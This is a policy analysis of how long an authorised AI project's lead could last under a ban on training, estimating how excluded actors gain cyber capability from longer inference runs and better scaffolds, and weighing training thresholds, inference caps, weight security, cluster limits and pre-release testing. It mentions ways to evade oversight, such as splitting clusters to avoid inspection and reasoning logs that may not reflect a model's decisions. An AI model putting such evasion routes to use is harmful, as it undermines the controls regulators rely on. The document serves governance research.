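Even if excluded actors used ten times more tokens every year, they would not keep up with the frontier. They would need 19 times more every year to match a doubling time of 4.7 months, and about 110 times more to match 2.9 months.

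The figure of 4.6 is probably too high for most of these actors, because it covers the whole world, including chips that the authorised project would buy. According to Epoch AI, ordinary computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the same period. An actor who also has to run more agents would have fewer extra tokens for each.

Growth of this kind ends at the plateau, which limits how much an actor can still gain, and the growth rate determines how soon the actor gets there. If a model stops improving at 500 million tokens, an actor who starts from 50 million can gain at most two doublings. That takes one year at a tenfold yearly rise and a year and a half at 4.6 times a year.

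For a single cyberattack, the gain from longer runs may come all at once, because even a small criminal group could afford runs long enough to reach the plateau on the first day. Growing budgets matter more for running large numbers of research agents.

Better scaffolds and other enhancements could keep raising the plateau. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues predicted further cheap gains because researchers were combining methods, improving old ones, and finding that some methods work only with larger models. A ban would cut excluded actors off from most gains that require larger models, but they could still combine and improve methods using the models they already have.

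The gain from combining methods is very hard to predict. Fine-tuning a model on a cleaned scientific dataset had a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on science benchmarks, and adding a majority vote over several answers raised it only to about 6. On mathematics benchmarks, the same addition raised the gain from at least 67 to more than 2,000. Davidson and colleagues had no estimate of how large such gains could be in total.

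Post-training had grown much faster than that by 2025. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. The article predicted that they could not sustain this pace for much more than a year, because post-training would soon use as much compute as the rest of training. Under a ban, excluded actors would reach the legal limit on further training much sooner, so this growth rate is a poor basis for forecasting what they could do.

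### A worked safe period

In this scenario, a group holds the best open-weight model when the ban begins and uses it for a cyberattack. The model has an 80% horizon of 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, like AISI's recent model. The danger threshold is an invented horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, because nobody has established the horizon at which such a model becomes dangerous.

Going from 40 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.9 doublings. Longer runs supply e × log₂(m) of them on the first day, and a better scaffold that multiplies the horizon by s supplies log₂(s). The remaining doublings have to come from gradual improvements, such as later scaffolds and small permitted training runs. If each one takes Y months, then

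safe period = Y × (5.9 − e × log₂(m) − log₂(s))

The low case has the smallest training-free gain and the high case the largest.

| Input or result | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget elasticity, e | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Plateau, in tokens (invented) | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| Scaffold multiplier, s (invented) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Months per later doubling, Y (invented) | 24 | 12 | 8 |
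| Horizon on the first day | 1.2 hours | 4 hours | 15 hours |
| Safe period without the first-day gain | 142 months | 71 months | 47 months |
| **Safe period** | **120 months** | **40 months** | **12 months** |

In the middle case, the step to 50 million tokens equals 12 months of frontier progress but shortens the safe period by 31 months, because excluded actors need a year for each doubling. The high case uses 8 months per doubling, the same as the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 estimate for the frontier, so it describes a ban that has not slowed excluded actors much.

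The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case to show which inputs matter most. The largest effects come first.

| Input | Values tried | Safe period |
|---|---|---|
| Months per later doubling | 24 or 8 | 80 or 27 months |
| Danger threshold | 160 or 10 hours | 64 or 16 months |
| Plateau | 10 or 100 million tokens | 56 or 33 months |
| Starting lag behind the frontier | 10 or 4 months | 46 or 31 months |
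| Scaffold multiplier | 1 or 2 | 40 or 28 months |
| Budget elasticity | 0.45 or 0.65 | 48 or 37 months |

The two inputs that affect the estimate most are both invented. Researchers have measured elasticity several times, and varying it within the measured range changes the estimate only slightly. More work on elasticity would therefore improve the estimate much less than deciding what level of capability is dangerous, or tracking how much better software improves fixed models each year.

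The starting model matters more for barred developers than the table shows, because some of them would hold a frontier model. Based on AISI's frontier figures, such a developer would start with a 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens. At one doubling a year, its safe period would be 18 months, compared with 40 months for the group with the open-weight model.

The estimate could also be too long for tasks that a computer can check. It uses an 80% success rate and a single run, while someone with a reliable checker might accept one success in five attempts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks between a month and several years as of March 2026, assuming the model can spend about as much as a person would cost for the same work. This range is the tentative judgement of one researcher, who expects a much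 lower horizon at 90% reliability. But if finding software flaws is like those tasks, excluded actors may already be past a 40-hour threshold for that stage of an attack, and the safe period would be zero.

Davidson and colleagues proposed handling this kind of uncertainty with a safety buffer, which means taking protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. First-day gains multiply the horizon by 6 in the middle case and by 22 in the high case. If the dangerous level is a horizon of 40 hours, protective measures would have to start when a model reaches about 6.6 hours in the middle case, or 1.8 hours in the high case, on a test with 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. AISI's frontier model, at roughly 2 hours, is already past the lower of these thresholds.

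The authorised project would reach the 40-hour threshold much earlier. Its models start at 14 hours, so they need only 1.5 more doublings, which would take four to seven months at the frontier's recent pace. In the middle case, the project would then have nearly three years to study such models and strengthen defences before excluded actors had one.

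## Decide which limits would lengthen the lead

The safe period depends on which models excluded actors hold, how much capability longer runs add to those models, and how quickly people find further improvements. A government that wants a longer lead has to change at least one of these. Rules on training do very little to limit the capability people add to a model afterwards.

### Why a training threshold misses later gains

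The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely.

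Nothing a user does later adds to that count. Training GLM-4.7, for example, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, and that figure stays the same even if a group gives the model 20 times as many tokens and a better scaffold.

Counting inference compute as well would hardly help. A model performs roughly 2 FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so a run of 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a millionth of the EU threshold, yet runs of this length produced some of the largest cyber gains.

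The Act can also cover a model below the threshold if the European Commission designates it, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the Act's code of practice requires monitoring after release. But the Commission can act only after somebody notices that an old model has become more capable, and a developer can't monitor copies that other people run privately.

Training thresholds are still useful. Ord wrote in an essay for Forethought that more inference would "derail" governance based on them, but later softened this to "potentially undermine". The milder wording fits the evidence better. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, so a cap on training still limits what new models can do. But that analysis covers single runs and leaves out the gains from repeated attempts.

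### Piochi's proposals

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes three additions to the EU code of practice, none of which requires a research breakthrough.

| Proposal | What it requires | How an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Inference budget declaration | The provider states the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model | Signed technical specifications and logs |
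| Multi-budget capability evaluations | Testers look for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget the provider offers | A benchmark with results at several budgets |
| Reasoning trace logging | The provider keeps the model's full written reasoning in high-risk uses | Access to the logs on request, and disclosure of training that makes the reasoning less faithful |

The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, so a model well below the EU threshold can be very capable. But R1 isn't an example of an existing model improving after release, because DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length.

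The budget declaration has a loophole, because it covers each call separately while a scaffold can make hundreds of calls on one task. Calls in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions used about 88,000 tokens each, mostly input. At that rate, a run of 100 million tokens takes about 1,100 calls, and each could stay within a modest reasoning budget. A declaration covering the whole task would be more informative.

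Open weights are a bigger problem. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the declaration works only where the provider controls the hardware. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would have developers publish the information in the model's documentation instead, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it. The logging proposal has a similar weakness, and a model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. Testing at several budgets is the most useful proposal for a monopoly, since developers can run the tests before release.

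### What two proposed agreements would do about inference

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves inference on existing models legal because, for public weights, "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". In declared facilities, inspectors may restrict the chips' speed or the connections between them to separate inference from training. Slow network cables, for example, would make large training runs impractical but still allow inference. A cluster could therefore pass every inspection while its owner used it for longer and longer inference runs.

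The draft's ban on research might do more to slow gains that require no training. The article mainly restricts research into training methods and chips, but the commentary extends the ban to "the algorithms used in pre-training, post-training, and inference", which could include scaffolds. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Writing scaffolds is much easier than doing that research, and the draft cites an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide.

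Under the draft, the technical body would also watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. It could respond by lowering the caps on training or the limit on the size of clusters that owners may keep outside declared facilities. Only the lower cluster limit would affect someone who already has the model's weights.

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes regulating inference directly, with a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model as well as a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training. A highly autonomous, general and intelligent system that exceeded either cap would be "Prohibited pending international agreed lift of compute cap". Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would also need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

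An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so Aguirre's permission rule starts at roughly 1,000 H100s and the cap equals about 100,000. Both limits are far too high to affect a single long run. At the speeds in the earlier cost estimate, one agent processes 100 million tokens in about 2.6 hours, using 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or one hundred-thousandth of the cap. The cap makes more sense for Aguirre's own purpose of preventing superintelligence.

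*Keep the Future Human* also describes chips that meter inference. A licence would cover a set amount of time, FLOP or possibly tokens, after which the user would need permission to continue. This could limit token budgets directly, but only on chips with the necessary controls. Aguirre expects software updates to add many such controls to existing chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline the updates.

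### Four measures in months

The table applies four measures to the middle case of the worked estimate, where a group with the best open-weight model has a safe period of 40 months.

| Measure | Input it changes | Example | Safe period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold strong weights before the ban | Starting model | The best public model is six months older | 55 months |
| Secure closed weights | Starting model | Security fails on the first day, and the group gets a frontier model | 18 months |
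| Limit or monitor large clusters | Months per later doubling | Each doubling takes 24 months instead of 12 (invented) | 80 months |
| Test at large token budgets | Starting model | Testers use only short runs, and a developer releases a frontier model by mistake | 18 months |

The second and fourth rows show the safe period if the measure fails, so the measure's benefit is the 22 months that the group would otherwise gain. The third row's figure of 80 months is the least reliable, because nobody has measured how much a limit on clusters would slow excluded actors.

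### Withholding strong weights

Each month that developers withhold their best weights before the ban adds about 2.6 months to the safe period. Models' time horizons have recently doubled every 4.7 months, while in the middle case excluded actors would take 12 months per doubling. Six months of withheld progress is 1.3 doublings, which would take them more than 15 months to make up. This assumes that open-weight models have been improving as fast as the frontier.

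The benefit could be larger, because older models often stop improving at smaller token budgets. If the older model stopped improving at 10 million tokens instead of 50 million, the safe period would rise from 55 months to 72.

Many people would be worse off, because open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed ones, and companies and researchers use them to keep confidential work on their own machines. They could still use older models during a six-month delay, but a permanent halt would hurt them more as those models aged.

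A rule in only one country would achieve little, since Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights, starting with biological weapons and similar risks. Developers who expected such a rule might also hurry to release their models before it took effect.

Withholding weights does not stop barred developers from keeping their own best models. A government would need a separate arrangement for those models, such as moving them into the authorised project.

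### Securing closed weights

Theft of the authorised project's model does more damage the later it happens. Once that model is past the danger threshold, stealing it would immediately end the safe period and close the frontier gap.

Expensive inference, which Ord notes takes some value away from stolen weights, offers little protection here because a single attempt on current models costs tens of dollars at most. Security is therefore worth its drawbacks throughout the monopoly. It would probably slow the project down, because fewer staff could work with the weights directly. It could also keep out independent researchers who might find faults in the models, and finding faults is one of the main reasons to want the extra time.

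Even good security can fail unnoticed, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The weights of barred developers also need protection, but a company that can no longer train new models may be less willing to pay for it.

Attackers can also misuse a model without stealing it. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. If the project sells access to its models, it will have to watch for users who misuse them or collect their outputs to train their own models. A project that served only its own staff would avoid most of this risk, but the public would lose the benefits of its best models.

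### Limiting or monitoring large clusters

The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s is low, but it still allows someone to run a useful model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up about 800. The criminal group in the cost estimate has eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. At 288 gigabytes each, eight would exceed the limit, but four would fit within it. At the speeds in that estimate, four chips could run roughly 80 to 500 attempts a day, at 50 million tokens per attempt, which is plenty for a cyberattack.

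Cluster limits would have more effect on AI research, because the 5,000 agents in the same estimate would need between 740 and 7,100 chips. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

An owner could try to avoid inspection by splitting a large cluster into small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that developers could do this even for frontier training. Inference is easier to split, because separate attempts don't have to communicate while they run. The 5,000 agents would need between 185 and 1,775 sites of four chips each. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to evade its rules, but inspectors would have to realise that the sites belonged together. Buying that many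 chips unnoticed would be hard, however, so records of chip sales might be more useful than searches for buildings.

Monitoring what people do with a declared cluster is harder than counting its chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous use of an old one. AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they miss. A monitor that could recognise forbidden AI research would also have to read a great deal of legitimate work, including trade secrets and medical records.

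A cluster limit seems worthwhile mainly against large research efforts. It would also widen the frontier gap if it applied only to actors outside the project, because the project could keep expanding its own clusters.

### Testing before release

Testing lengthens the lead only if a bad result can stop a release. It is the cheapest of the four measures. At the prices AISI listed in July 2026, ten runs of 100 million tokens on each of 100 tasks would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 or $85,000 with Claude Opus 4.6. Designing the tasks and timing human experts on them would probably cost more than the runs.

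Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The developer of a closed model can update the answer and restrict access later. Because access to released weights can't be restricted, the timespan for an open-weight model has to cover the whole monopoly, and testing should continue until larger budgets stop improving the results.

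Such a test already includes the gain from longer runs, so the remaining margin only has to cover later scaffolds and other gradual improvements. If a government wants T months of protection and these improvements double a model's horizon every Y months, the horizon at release should be below the danger threshold divided by 2 to the power T/Y. For three years of protection from a 40-hour threshold, the limit is 5 hours if the horizon doubles every year and 1.8 hours if it doubles every eight months. AISI's recent model, with a horizon of 4 hours at 50 million tokens, would meet the first limit but not the second.

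Choosing the margin therefore means partly guessing how future scaffolds will perform. Goemans and colleagues describe a new way of combining repeated answers that let an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Testers might also lack resources that a state has, such as knowledge of secret software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. A margin based on public scaffolds would miss the improvement from such resources, which Goemans and colleagues call an asset gain.

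A very wide margin has a drawback too, since it would keep useful models from the public because of improvements that may never happen. It would make sense to set a wider margin for open weights, which nobody can recall, than for a model that its developer can withdraw.

### Ordinary users and defenders

The most serious objection to limits on inference is that people get nearly all the benefits of AI by running models. A token limit would restrict a programmer with a long software job as well as a criminal, because both may need tens of millions of tokens. Cluster limits do less harm because most people already use AI through large data centres. Under the draft agreement, owners who had to move their chips to a declared facility could also still use them remotely.

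Limits also restrict defenders. A hospital or small company may want to run an open-weight model on its own network to find flaws before criminals do. If it could not download a strong model, it would depend on the authorised project or another provider, and might have to give outsiders access to private code.

One reply is that the project could use its larger inference capacity to do much of this work for everyone. At Vidoc Security's cost of less than $30 per file, scanning a system of 300,000 files would cost less than $9 million. The project would also have stronger models than the attackers and, in the middle case, almost three years to use them.

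However, once a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm and repair it, and thousands of organisations then have to install the update. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack important systems that nobody has yet secured, and they doubt that defence can keep up with some threats, possibly including biological weapons. The reply is therefore much stronger for widely used software than for biology.

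Where defence works, it lengthens the safe period by raising the danger threshold. If repairs meant that a damaging cyberattack required an 80-hour horizon rather than a 40-hour one, excluded actors would need one more doubling of the horizon, which would take another year in the middle case.
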